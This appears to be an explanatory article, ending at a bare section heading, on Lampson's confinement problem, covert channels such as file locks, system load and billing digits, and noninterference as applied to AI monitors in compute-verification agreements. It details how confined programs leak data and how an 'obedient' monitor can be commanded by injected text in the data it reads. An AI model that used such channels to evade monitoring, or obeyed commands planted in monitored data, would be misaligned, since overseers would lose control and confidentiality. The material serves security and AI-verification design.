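# The confinement problem: Lampson's 1973 definition and its use in the design of AI monitors

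## The problem Lampson posed: using a service without letting it pass on what it learns

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass that data to anyone except the party that called it. Butler Lampson, then a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page note in *Communications of the ACM*. He had in mind the shared computers of the time, on which many people's programs ran side by side. The same problem has since come up wherever one party runs another party's software on its own confidential data, most recently in the design of AI monitors, which are programs that read what an AI system or a data centre is doing and report on it. Outsiders must also be unable to give such a monitor orders, a requirement that Lampson's definition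 does not include.

### Customer, service and owner

A program that prepares tax returns illustrates the problem. The client gives it a year's accounts, including salary, debts, medical bills and donations, and gets back a completed return. A software company wrote the program and charges a fee for each use. In Lampson's vocabulary, the client is the customer, the tax program is the service and the company is the service's owner. (Strictly, his customer is the program that calls the service, though he soon writes of it as a person with data to protect.) The client does not want the company to have the accounts, but cannot easily find out what the company put in the code. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues use tax preparation and genomic screening as examples in *Ryoan*, a design for running untrusted services on secret data, and observe that users of such services have to trust them whether they wish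 to or not.

Access control, the ordinary tool for protecting data, decides which users and programs may read or change which files. Lampson regarded it as well enough understood by 1973. A customer could already run an untrustworthy program in a controlled environment, and a cautious customer would give it access only to the items it needed for input or output. This protects the tax client's letters, since a program that cannot open them cannot leak them. It does not protect the accounts, because the program must read them to prepare the tax return. Once the client has rightly granted that access, access control does not limit what the program does with the information it has read. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of access control and credits Lampson's note with exposing it.

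The limitation persisted from the shared computers of the 1970s to the early web. In *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, Myers (1999) found the web's common security mechanisms "either too restrictive or too weak". His example was Java, whose restrictions on small downloaded programs prevented many useful applications but still let malicious ones leak private information. Two years earlier, in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) had written that users needed a way to share information with code they distrusted while still controlling how that code spread it further.

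The tax program cannot be cut off from the company completely, because the company has to see a bill in order to be paid. If the program sets the amount of the bill, it can hide information in the last digits. Lampson listed several other routes of this sort, some much less obvious than a bill.

### Bad work leaves evidence and a leak usually does not

Lampson saw two ways the service could injure its customer even if access control worked perfectly. It might not perform as advertised, or it might send the customer's input to the service's owner. He treated these problems differently. He knew of no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, which means establishing that the code does what its supplier claims. But the customer at least has the incorrect output, such as a faulty return from the tax program, and can use it to support a claim for compensation.

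A customer usually can't tell that a service has leaked their data. The tax return is correct and the fee is the usual one, but the company has a copy of the accounts. Contracts, lawsuits and reputation keep many suppliers honest, but they are weakest against leaks because they depend on somebody noticing the breach. Lampson thought there was "some hope for technical safeguards" against leaks, and his note is about those safeguards.

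### What confinement is, and what it is not

Lampson wanted to be able to confine an arbitrary program, by which he meant that no program, however it was written, could leak data while confined. Some programs might not work under confinement. For example, a tax program that tries to send a user's data back to its author may stop, and the system may catch the attempt.

Confinement is a constraint that somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not a trait of the program, as Lampson says explicitly. The same tax program may run confined on one machine and unconfined on another, with no change to its code. A customer who cannot inspect the software therefore doesn't need to establish that it is trustworthy, only that the environment in which it runs gives it no way to pass anything on. The statement "this program is confined" is also incomplete until one knows what confines it.

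In Lampson's setting, the customer has to trust the supervisor, roughly what is now called the operating system, because it cannot itself run under confinement. Lampson calls a program trusted if the customer believes that it will not leak the data or help a confined program to do so. The program may or may not deserve that trust. Security engineers still use the word in this way, which can mislead newcomers who take "trusted" as praise, when it means that the security of the whole depends on that component.

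A channel is any path by which information can get from the service to somebody else. Files, messages and the bill are all channels, and so is the load that a program puts on a shared machine if another program can measure it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority a service acts, which in the tax example is the client. The term comes from the literature on access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a widely read 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Its glossary also describes confinement as giving a "borrowed program" access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release them.

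### The second half: no commands from others

All of this concerns what goes out of the service. Designers of AI monitors also care about what comes in, and they need two conditions to hold together:

- The no-leak condition: nobody but the principal learns anything from the service, apart from disclosures that the parties have agreed on.
- The no-command condition: nobody but the principal can change what the service does or which rules it applies.

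Lampson's 1973 note defines only the no-leak condition. Lampson also says that the service needs protection from intrusion by its customer, since it may be a proprietary program or hold private data of its own, but he sets this aside as interesting but outside his concern. Protecting the owner's property from the customer is also different from the no-command condition, which protects the customer's interests against everyone else, including the owner.

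Lampson's note also considers a service that does not perform as advertised. If the software company secretly instructed the tax program to overlook certain deductions, the client would get a wrong return. Lampson was content to leave such failures to certification and claims for compensation, because the wrong output is itself evidence. This reasoning does not carry over well to monitors. The tax client can take the return to a second accountant, but a government that receives the verdict "no violation" from a monitor inside a foreign data centre usually cannot see the data behind it, so a false verdict looks just like a true one. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems when both sides have secrets to keep, describes how a dishonest computing provider could violate both privacy, by looking at the data on its machines, and veracity, by running a different program from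 the one requested and sending back false results.

Several earlier texts combined the two directions. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "complete isolation" as a system that separates principals into compartments with no flow of "information or control" between them. This covers both directions, but only for compartments that don't interact at all, and their entry for the borrowed program covers only release. In *SIF*, a framework for building secure web applications, Chong, Vikram and Myers control both the confidential information that flows out to users and the low-integrity information, meaning data the application should not rely on, that flows in from them. Lampson (2006) also combined the two in a set of lecture slides, *Practical Principles for Computer Security*. He attached labels to data that can record how secret or how trustworthy it is, and required a clearance of anyone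 who would "release or act on" it. Releasing data falls under the no-leak condition, and acting on untrustworthy data is how a service comes to obey the wrong person. The two-part requirement for monitors therefore has precedents in the study of information flow, but it would be a mistake to cite the 1973 note for it.

A practical reason for keeping the halves together is that anyone who can rewrite a monitor's rules can tell it to disclose what it reads. A no-leak condition without a no-command condition may therefore last only until the next software update. David "davidad" Dalrymple addressed this problem in his original proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a mechanism that would check the use of AI chips on the device itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the proposal as a device that would enforce rules agreed on by many parties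 and would not need to send information back to any authority. The rules would also restrict what later rules could contain, so no update could require the device to report. The same publication describes key parts of this vision as likely infeasible, both technically and politically, at least for the first versions.

### From confining an AI to confining its monitor

Writers on AI took up the confinement problem with the AI in the place of the service. According to *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating hostile AI models, I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1966 for what might follow once a machine surpassed human reasoning, and later writers asked whether one could keep such a machine in a box that limited what it could learn and do. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the question into a computer security problem.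 His paper, *Leakproofing the singularity*, defines the Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside through any channel, legitimate or covert, without permission from the authority in charge.

In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, Yampolskiy quotes Lampson's 1973 definition and reproduces his rules. As an example of a hidden channel, he suggests that an AI in control of a processor's cooling fan could use it to signal in Morse code. He doubts that anyone can confine a superintelligent machine securely for long, and hopes mainly to gain researchers some time.

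The problem changed when it was applied to AI. Lampson's customer fears that a secret will reach the owner of the service. Yampolskiy fears what the AI could do to the world if it could communicate with it, whether or not an owner outside receives any information. The monitor also gets little attention as a possible source of trouble, and if it appears at all, it is as a safeguard. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) did recognize in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that a monitor could be a target, since disconnecting a laboratory from the internet does nothing to protect the monitoring systems inside it from the AI under test. But they focused on shielding the monitor from the AI and did not ask who else might be using the monitor.

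Many current designs still make the same division. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, assumes that an AI agent may be fully adversarial and routes all its effects on the outside through a monitor that can refuse them. The paper assumes that the monitor is trusted and correct. That assumption is sensible if one company runs the agent, owns the data and operates the monitor, but much less so if one party controls the monitor and the monitor reads another party's secrets.

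The hardest version of that case is an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for it that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The prover runs the data centre and has to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the verifier checks. The design must prevent the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the verifier from using the device to extract the prover's proprietary information. The verifier therefore receives only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to its records without revealing them.

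A monitor in this position handles sensitive information. The related working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that the captured evidence contains business secrets and customer data, and says the system should be secure against both the data centre's owner and the verifier. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the evidence can identify every forward pass (one run of a model over one input), as well as which hardware performed it and when. A monitor that leaked this evidence would give a rival state a detailed picture of how a company uses its machines.

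Lampson's roles need some adjustment to fit such a case, because his customer both supplied the data and received the result, whereas here the prover supplies the data and the verifier receives the result. The monitor therefore serves the verifier but also has to keep secrets from it. The two sides have to agree beforehand on the form of the verdict, which becomes the agreed disclosure that the no-leak condition allows. They may also need to agree on the commands the monitor will carry out. *Auditor in a box* describes a language model that reads private data inside a sealed-off part of a processor and carries out only commands that both parties have agreed on, which in effect makes them jointly its principal.

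The monitor's verdict also has consequences for others, whereas a tax calculation seldom affects anyone but the client. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and recalls the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It also warns that detection deters little if a cheat can pass off a violation as a malfunction. A government looking for a pretext to leave the agreement would gain from setting off a false alarm, and one that was cheating would gain from suppressing a true one, so either might have good reason to try to give the monitor orders.

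## Lampson's leaks and the rules that block them

A monitor can leak what it reads through its verdict and through other routes. Lampson listed such routes, numbered 0 to 6, before he stated rules for blocking them.

### Seven ways out

The simplest leak is possible if the tax program can keep data between calls. It stores the client's accounts and hands them over when the company calls it. The program can also write the accounts to a permanent file in the company's directory, where the company can collect them later. It can use a temporary file instead, which a system can hardly forbid because programs create such files for legitimate work. The program grants the company access to the file, and the company checks for it repeatedly and reads it before the program finishes and the file disappears. The program can also use the system's message facility to send the accounts to another program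 that the company is running.

These four leaks misuse things meant to store or carry data. The bill is also meant to carry data, but the customer cannot block it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to somewhere between a few bits and tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. In a variant of this leak, the owner pays for the computing resources the service uses and sees how much machine time each call took, so the service can encode data in that amount. If the customer pays instead, this leak disappears.

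Lampson credited the two subtlest leaks, file locks and system load, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. A program can signal through the load by varying its mix of computing and input or output, or its paging rate (how often it makes the machine fetch blocks of memory from disk). Another program on the same machine can read the signal from changes in its own speed. Other users' activity disturbs the signal, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets a message through reliably as long as the first program has any effect on the second. For example, if each observation gives the right bit only 60 times in 100, the sender can repeat every bit 101 times and the receiver can take the majority. The result is then right about 98 times in 100, at a hundredth of the speed, though better codes lose less speed.

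Few people took this leak seriously at first. T. H. Van Vleck recalled in a 1990 conference poster, reproduced on Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, that around 1976 he told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Whatever one typed into the first, the second typed out a few seconds later. The first process sent data by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The second read the same pages and timed how long they took to arrive, since a page already in memory arrives faster. The link ran at teletype speed, with an occasional X where the two processes had fallen out of step. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes the paging rate as the classic timing channel, very noisy but usable when the system is otherwise lightly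 loaded, though Mullen's version worked under average load.

Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the question of whether anybody had used a covert channel in earnest went unanswered for many years because it was sensitive. The cryptographer Bob Morris finally gave a one-word answer, "Yes," at a workshop.

### How a file lock carries a message

Many systems do not let one program write a file while another is reading it, because the reader could get a half-changed version. A program that tries to open a file in use gets an error. This safety measure is not meant for communication, but the error also reveals that another program is using the file at that moment.

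Suppose the tax program may only read a certain file and the company may write to it. In Lampson's construction, their programs can communicate through this file without writing anything into it. A program sets a value to "true" by opening the file and to "false" by closing it. The other program reads the value by trying to open the file. An error means "true". If the attempt succeeds, the value is "false", and the program immediately closes the file again to leave the value unchanged. A program setting "true" keeps trying until it succeeds, since the other program may be testing the file at that instant.

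One such variable is not enough to send a stream of bits. The receiver could not tell two 1s in succession from one long 1, and the sender would not know when it was safe to change the value. Lampson therefore used three files, which he named data, sendclock and receiveclock. With both clock files closed at the start, each bit takes five steps:

1. The sender sets data to the bit it wants to send, then opens sendclock to announce that the bit is ready.
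2. The receiver, which has been testing sendclock, finds it open. It tests data, records the bit and opens receiveclock as an acknowledgement.
3. The sender finds receiveclock open and closes sendclock.
4. The receiver finds sendclock closed and closes receiveclock.
5. The sender finds receiveclock closed and starts on the next bit.

A salary of 52,000 has 16 binary digits, so it takes 16 rounds to send it to the company. Each step is an attempt to open or close a file that the program is allowed to use, so access control doesn't block the leak.

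The acknowledgements travel the other way, from the company to the program. The US government's guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of computer security manuals, notes that such synchronising signals may be indistinguishable from data. The same three files could therefore carry instructions to the program, which would also breach the no-command condition.

In Lampson's remedy, the supervisor copies a file whenever somebody tries to write to it while a confined program is reading it. The confined program continues reading from the copy, and the writer proceeds with no sign that anyone was reading. The company can now always open the file, so it always reads "false". In *Confinement*, a set of lecture slides, Hook (2007) adds that the supervisor can wait to make the copy until a conflicting write occurs, so it usually doesn't have to make one.

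### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted his examples into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load. All his examples except the bill and the system load are storage channels. File locks are included because the supervisor records which files are open, and two programs can use that record to pass information.

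Later writers changed Lampson's categories. According to Millen, specialists now count both storage and timing channels as covert, and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as cases of information hiding, in which two parties are allowed to communicate but hide extra information in the permitted content. Millen's standard example is a secret message in the lowest two bits of every pixel in a picture. In this wider and now usual sense, a covert channel is any path that carries information but wasn't meant to, which includes the file locks.

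The line between storage and timing channels is not firm. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a channel that uses the arm of a shared disk. The receiver reads something on cylinder 150 and leaves the arm there. The sender then reads cylinder 140 to send a 1, or cylinder 160 to send a 0. The receiver next requests cylinders 139 and 161 together. The disk serves the nearer one first as the arm continues its sweep, so the order of the two answers reveals the bit. The receiver needs no clock, but the sender has not stored anything in the usual sense. *The Rainbow Books* acknowledge that the two kinds of channel are not fundamentally distinct in theory, and keep both names for consistency with the government's evaluation criteria.

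### From memorylessness to masking

Lampson's rules address these leaks more or less in order. First, a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. This blocks the program that stores the accounts until its owner calls. Lampson took the requirement for granted, since most systems of the time made it easy to enforce. The drawback is that a memoryless tax program cannot carry last year's figures forward, so the customer has to supply them again.

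A memoryless program can still leak data while it is running. Lampson's next rule, total isolation, prevents this: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." A call means any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The rule is sufficient, but Lampson described it as quite impractical. The lock example shows that the program could make no requests to the supervisor, even to open a file. The load example is a bigger obstacle, because a program calls the supervisor implicitly whenever it reads input, needs a page of memory or uses up its turn on the processor.

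Total isolation is also stricter than necessary. The tax program can safely call another supplier's currency converter as long as the converter cannot leak either. The rule of transitivity therefore requires that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the called program must also be confined. The supervisor is the last program in this chain, so it has to be trustworthy, and the leaks through locks and load show how hard such a supervisor is to write. Lampson thought the storage channels were fairly straightforward to close, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage the supervisor keeps.

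Lampson proposed masking for the two remaining leaks, the bill and the load. Under masking, the caller rather than the confined program determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels.

Suppose the tax program can bill a client any amount from 20.00 to 30.23, to the cent. There are 1,024 such amounts, so each bill can carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That is enough to reveal which 500-wide band the client's income falls in, for incomes up to 512,000. Monthly bills could give the company 120 bits a year. Allowing only four prices would reduce the leak to 2 bits per bill. If the company instead publishes a tariff of 15 plus 2 for every form in the return, a client with four forms works out that the price is 23 and puts that figure on the order. The bill can then only be 23, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

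Lampson granted that letting customers write their own bills seems absurd at first, but he observed that industry already bought goods this way, through purchase orders that the supplier could reject. He added that a trusted intermediary could compute the price automatically from the tariff. The company in the example still learns how many forms the client filed, but the client could see this from the tariff before agreeing to it, and the program cannot influence the number. The right to reject an order needs more care than Lampson gave it, because a program that may refuse after reading the accounts can send one bit by choosing whether to refuse. It should therefore have to accept or refuse before it sees them. Recomputation, in which a verifier checks that a prover had no freedom in choosing an output, is a modern form of masking.

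### Enforcement and its price

A customer can specify a pattern of system load as easily as a price, but the program might not follow it. The bill is a single figure that the customer can fill in, while the program produces its load continuously as it runs. Lampson therefore added the rule of enforcement, which requires the supervisor to make sure that whatever the program sends through covert channels matches the customer's specification. He mentioned slowing the program down and generating spurious disk accesses as ways to do this, and called the task "conceptually straightforward".

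Enforcing a specified pattern can be very wasteful. If the customer specifies ten milliseconds of processor time and one disk access in every hundred milliseconds, a tax return that needs two seconds of computing takes twenty. The supervisor has to make a pointless disk access when the program needs none, and let the processor idle when the program needs less than its ten milliseconds. The pattern also has to continue after the return is ready, since the finishing time would itself be a signal. Van Vleck came to the same view of the Multics channels. Closing the one that Mullen had demonstrated would have required extra bookkeeping and page reads. Closing a similar channel through demand for the processor would have required the scheduler to reserve time slots for the more secret work and leave them idle when that work did not need them.

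Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who would accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels instead of blocking them. Millen describes one of the simplest ways to do this, a system setting that delays every request a program makes to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. An administrator can make the leak rate as low as desired by increasing the delay, but this also slows everything else down. Another technique, "fuzzy time", makes the system clock slightly and randomly wrong so that programs cannot measure delays precisely.

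Designers of systems for AI agents have arrived at much the same remedies. *AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system design for autonomous agents, collects outgoing requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to fixed block sizes and limits the rate at which agents can send anything. Its stated aim is to reduce covert channels to a low bandwidth that operators can model and watch, rather than to eliminate them. One leak it lists closely resembles Lampson's example of the bill: an agent that could give several equally good summaries of a document can send information by its choice among them. For highly sensitive settings, it proposes restricting outputs to fixed templates and lists of permitted values. The same issue arises with how much information a monitor's verdict can carry.

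### Which channels a security kernel can close

Masking and enforcement work only on channels that somebody has identified. Lampson wrote that the number of possible channels through a supervisor was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that its designers would have to list them all and block each one. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He therefore treated his own examples, which covered the full range of possibilities he could think of, as a sufficient list for a "plausibility argument". (He counted six, although the numbering gives seven, presumably because memorylessness had already dealt with the first.) His rules support only the conclusion that the program is confined if the list is complete and the supervisor blocks or masks everything on it.

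Schroeder de Witt reads Lampson as suspecting that it may be routinely impossible to guarantee confinement in such systems. That goes somewhat further than the 1973 text. Lampson doubted that anyone could prove a list of channels complete, but he also explicitly argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible.

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Steven Lipner (1975) of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, asked what a supervisor could be proved to do. He addressed storage with a formal policy on who may write what. If one can prove that an operating system never lets a borrowed program write to storage in violation of the policy, the program cannot use that storage to pass information to its author. A security kernel, the small core of an operating system that enforces its security rules, can enforce this policy because every write passes through it.

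Lipner named two policies that would work. The *-property (pronounced "star property") forbids a program with access to secret data from writing to anything with a lower classification. The high-water-mark rule instead gives each new object, such as a file, the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Jerome Saltzer of MIT observed that the high-water-mark rule allows a new leak if less privileged programs can detect that an object exists, whatever its classification. A confined program can then send 10 bits by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects. Saltzer thought that the *-property avoided this problem because it appeared to prohibit detectable object creation, and he proposed renaming it the "confinement property".

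Experience with real kernels made that look optimistic. Millen had just proved mathematically that an experimental kernel at MITRE satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, the formal model to which the *-property belongs. The kernel's designer then explained at a meeting how a program working on secret data could signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". The proof was correct, but it covered only the objects that the model described. The remaining disk space was evidently not one of them, which was the same difficulty Lampson had with lists.

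Lipner traced the remaining covert channels to the perception of time by the program and its author, and suggested a scheme for closing them. In a passage that Hook quotes, he wrote that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Taking away the clock does not solve the problem. As Shmatikov summarises Lipner's point, any process can roughly estimate the time by counting the instructions it has executed, and can affect the timing of others by running for a while and then stopping. A kernel that checks reads and writes does not block this kind of leak, because each read and write is permitted. In Mullen's demonstration, as Van Vleck noted, the sender only read pages it was entitled to read, and the receiver only read pages and looked at the clock.

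Van Vleck concluded that permissions were not enough on their own. He proposed that a user working at the secret level be allowed to run only programs that somebody had examined for hidden signalling and certified for that level. He expected this to be easier than examining a kernel. However, it would give up Lampson's aim of confining an arbitrary program without certifying it. It also requires code that an examiner can understand, which is hard to achieve for a program that has learned its behaviour from data.

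### Searching for channels systematically

If no proof covers channels that its model leaves out, the next best thing is an orderly search. Richard Kemmerer of the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the best-known method in 1983. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, starts by listing every resource that more than one process can read or alter, together with its attributes. A file, for instance, has contents, but it also has the attribute of being locked or not. The attributes form the rows of a table and the system's operations form the columns. The analyst then marks each cell with an R if the operation refers to the attribute and an M if it modifies it. Kemmerer worked through a toy system with ten attributes and eight operations, of which this is a small part:

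| Attribute of a file | Open for reading | Lock for writing | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of processes now reading it | R, M | R | R | |
| Locked or not | R | R, M | | R |
| Contents | | | R | M |

An attribute can carry a message only if one process can change it and another can detect the change, so the analyst can discard every row that lacks either an R or an M. Before discarding any rows, the analyst has to fill in indirect references. Suppose logging in consults the password file and then updates a list of active users, and another operation reads that list. That operation may reveal something about the passwords without accessing the password file, so its column also needs an R in the password row.

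Five attributes remained in the toy system. For each operation that could sense them, Kemmerer asked whether the two processes already had a permitted way to communicate, whether the receiver learned anything useful, and whether sender and receiver were the same process. Four combinations of attribute and operation were left as potential channels, and they involved two attributes: whether a file was locked, and which processes were reading it. One of these combinations, which Kemmerer found methodically with the table, is close to the leak Fraser had thought of unaided in 1973. The sender opens a file to send a 1, and the receiver, which may only write, tries to lock it and fails.

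The analyst still has to find a way to start the two processes and keep them in step, which Kemmerer said takes imagination and insight. Timing channels have separate criteria, including that both processes have some time reference and that the sender can change how long the receiver waits. Finally, the analyst estimates how fast each channel could carry data and decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it.

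Kemmerer's example of such an estimate uses two processes that take turns on one processor. The sender encodes a number as the number of microseconds it runs before giving up the processor. If switching between the two takes 1,000 microseconds, a turn that carries n bits needs up to 1,000 + 2ⁿ microseconds. At one bit a turn, the channel carries 998 bits per second. The rate peaks at 6,369 with eight bits a turn and falls to 805 with fourteen, because the sender takes so long to send each number. These figures assume a machine with no other work and no variation in switching time, so a real channel would be slower.

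Kemmerer and his colleagues also applied the method to a secure device that connected a computer to a network. The fastest channel they found could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case, though 20 was typical, and the designers changed the device to block or slow the leaks. Shmatikov cites a similar analysis of the Secure Xenix operating system. Of 140 variables that programs could both see and alter, 90 were shared and 25 could serve as covert channels. One kind of channel there used the number of files created, much as Saltzer had described in 1975. Millen recalls that engineers liked Kemmerer's method better than the automated tools of the period, which reported channels that did not exist and needed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing.

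Kemmerer said that the method raises confidence that an analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. A table built from an English description misses whatever the description leaves out. For example, the description of the toy system puts no size limit on the set of processes reading a file, but a real system has a limit, and a program could signal by filling the set. The published method also assumes a single processor on which only one process is active at a time. *The Rainbow Books* describe a channel outside that assumption, in which two programs on separate processors compete for the same connection to memory and one measures how long its own accesses take. Giving each processor its own cache reduces the competition but does not remove the channel.

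Some channels come from reversible design decisions. In Unix, the command that removes a directory fails if the directory is not empty, which tells a less privileged user whether a more privileged one has put files there. Multics did not have this leak because it let users remove directories with files in them, but changing Unix to match would break programs that rely on its behaviour. Other channels run through processors, memory and their connections, and *The Rainbow Books* hold that these appear under any specification as long as programs share the hardware. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, therefore called for fundamental changes in the architecture of systems that handle several levels of secrecy. Millen mentions their idea for sharing data from a disk server with no covert channels at all. Nobody built it, and he suspected that sponsors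 found it comforting to believe that covert channels could not be eliminated and did not want to give up that belief.

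## Specifying the property: what others may learn and what they may change

A list of channels helps an analyst find leaks, but it does not define what it means for a system to have none. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) offered a definition, called noninterference, that does not mention channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

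### Deleting one party's inputs

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a state machine. The state is everything the system stores at a given moment, and each command from a user can move the system to a new state. In slightly simplified notation, the definition uses these terms:

- w is a history, meaning a finite sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it.
- view(w, u) is everything that user u sees after the system has started from its initial state and carried out w.
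- G and H are groups of users.
- purge(w, G) is what remains of w after deleting every command that came from a member of G.

Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible history w and every user u in H,

view(w, u) = view(purge(w, G), u)

The left side is what u sees, and the right side is what u would have seen if the members of G had done nothing. If the two are always equal, u cannot tell whether G did anything, so G cannot send u even one bit.

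Lampson's file-lock leak fails this test. When the tax program has the file open, the company's attempt to open it produces an error. If we delete the tax program's commands from the history, the same attempt succeeds. The company sees different results in the two cases, so the program interferes with the company, and the test detects this without anyone having to identify locks as a channel. The definition also covers the leak that Saltzer noticed, in which a program signals by creating objects. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file must not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever others have done with it.

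Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes that the output function includes all the information the system gives to a user. If an analyst leaves out how long a reply takes, a system can satisfy the formula and still leak information through timing, much as Millen's proof missed the disk quota. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside how the system identifies its users and what users can deduce by combining facts they are entitled to have.

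### A toy monitor

Suppose two states have agreed to limit how many chips a single computing job may use. A monitor in one state's data centre reads a record of each job and displays "clear" or "alarm" for the latest one. It can apply a limit of either 100 or 500 chips. The two states together are the principal, so a command to change the limit is valid only if both have signed it. The data centre is the watched system. Outsiders include the verifier's inspector, who may read the display but has no authority over the monitor when acting alone.

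Strict noninterference between the watched system and the inspector would make the monitor useless. If the limit is 100 and a job uses 300 chips, the display shows "alarm". Without the job it would show "clear". Any monitor that ever raises an alarm therefore fails, and the verdict has to be an exception. Let disclosure(w) be what the parties have agreed to reveal after history w, in this case the verdict on the latest job under the limit that the principal last set. The no-leak condition then compares two histories:

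If two cases differ only in the watched system's inputs, and the permitted disclosure is the same in both, then every outsider sees the same thing in both.

An inspector who knows the verdict can therefore learn nothing more about the job from the monitor.

The no-command condition also needs an exception. If nobody but the principal could influence the monitor in any way, it could not read the job records. The rule must not depend on anyone else's inputs, but the verdict may depend on the data. Let rule(w) be the rule that the monitor would actually apply to the next job after history w. The condition is:

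rule(w) = rule(purge(w, everyone except the principal))

This condition is ordinary noninterference with an imaginary observer who sees only the rule. Goguen and Meseguer give a close precedent, a policy under which only a designated security officer can change the table of permissions. The condition for the monitor applies to every input, including job records. A record containing the words "limit 500" must not change the limit, which is hard to guarantee if the monitor is a language model.

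Three designs show how the conditions work. The plain monitor displays only the verdict and accepts only signed changes to the limit. The numbered monitor does the same but also displays a reference number, which is the size of the job. The obedient monitor displays only the verdict but accepts a new limit from anyone. In every history below, the principal first sets the limit to 100.

| What happens next | Plain | Numbered | Obedient |
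|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A job uses 80 chips | clear | clear, 80 | clear |
| 2. A job uses 95 chips | clear | clear, 95 | clear |
| 3. A job uses 300 chips | alarm | alarm, 300 | alarm |
| 4. An outsider sends "limit 500", then a job uses 300 chips | alarm | alarm, 300 | clear |
| 5. An outsider sends "limit 500", then a job uses 600 chips | alarm | alarm, 600 | alarm |

The plain monitor satisfies both conditions. The numbered monitor satisfies the no-command condition, since only the principal can change its limit. It fails the no-leak condition because its displays differ between histories 1 and 2, even though the agreed disclosure is "clear" in both.

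No single run of the numbered monitor reveals the fault. A display of "clear, 80" looks harmless until one sees that a different job would have produced a different number. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point. A safety property requires that a system never do some undesirable thing, so one bad run is enough to show that it fails. Security properties are subtler, and a designer cannot capture them simply by forbidding certain behaviours.

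The obedient monitor fails the no-command condition in history 4, where it applies a limit of 500 although the principal's inputs alone would have kept it at 100. It also fails the no-leak condition. The agreed disclosure in histories 4 and 5 is "alarm", because both jobs exceed the principal's limit, but the monitor displays "clear" for one and "alarm" for the other. The outsider who sent the command therefore learns whether the job used more than 500 chips. If the monitor accepted any number as a limit, the outsider could halve the range of possible sizes with each new command, and ten commands would reveal the exact size of any job up to 1,024 chips.

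A monitor that always displays "clear" satisfies both conditions. The conditions restrict who can learn from the monitor and who can command it, but they do not require its verdicts to be correct, so correctness must be specified separately.

### Checking one step at a time

Both conditions apply to every possible history, and no tester can try them all. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's solution, the unwinding theorem, which replaces whole histories with single commands. The analyst first decides, for each party, which states of the system look alike to that party. The system satisfies noninterference if three things hold:

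1. Whenever two states look alike to a party, that party gets the same output in both.
2. Whenever two states look alike to a party, they still look alike to it after the same command.
3. A command from someone who must not interfere with a party leaves the state looking the same to that party.

If these requirements hold for every single command, they hold by induction for a history of any length. To prove the no-command condition for the plain monitor, an analyst considers the imaginary observer who sees only the limit. Job records and unsigned messages do not change the limit, and a signed command sets it to a value that does not depend on anything else, which completes the proof. The obedient monitor breaks the third requirement with its first unsigned command.

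### Secrecy and integrity as opposite orderings

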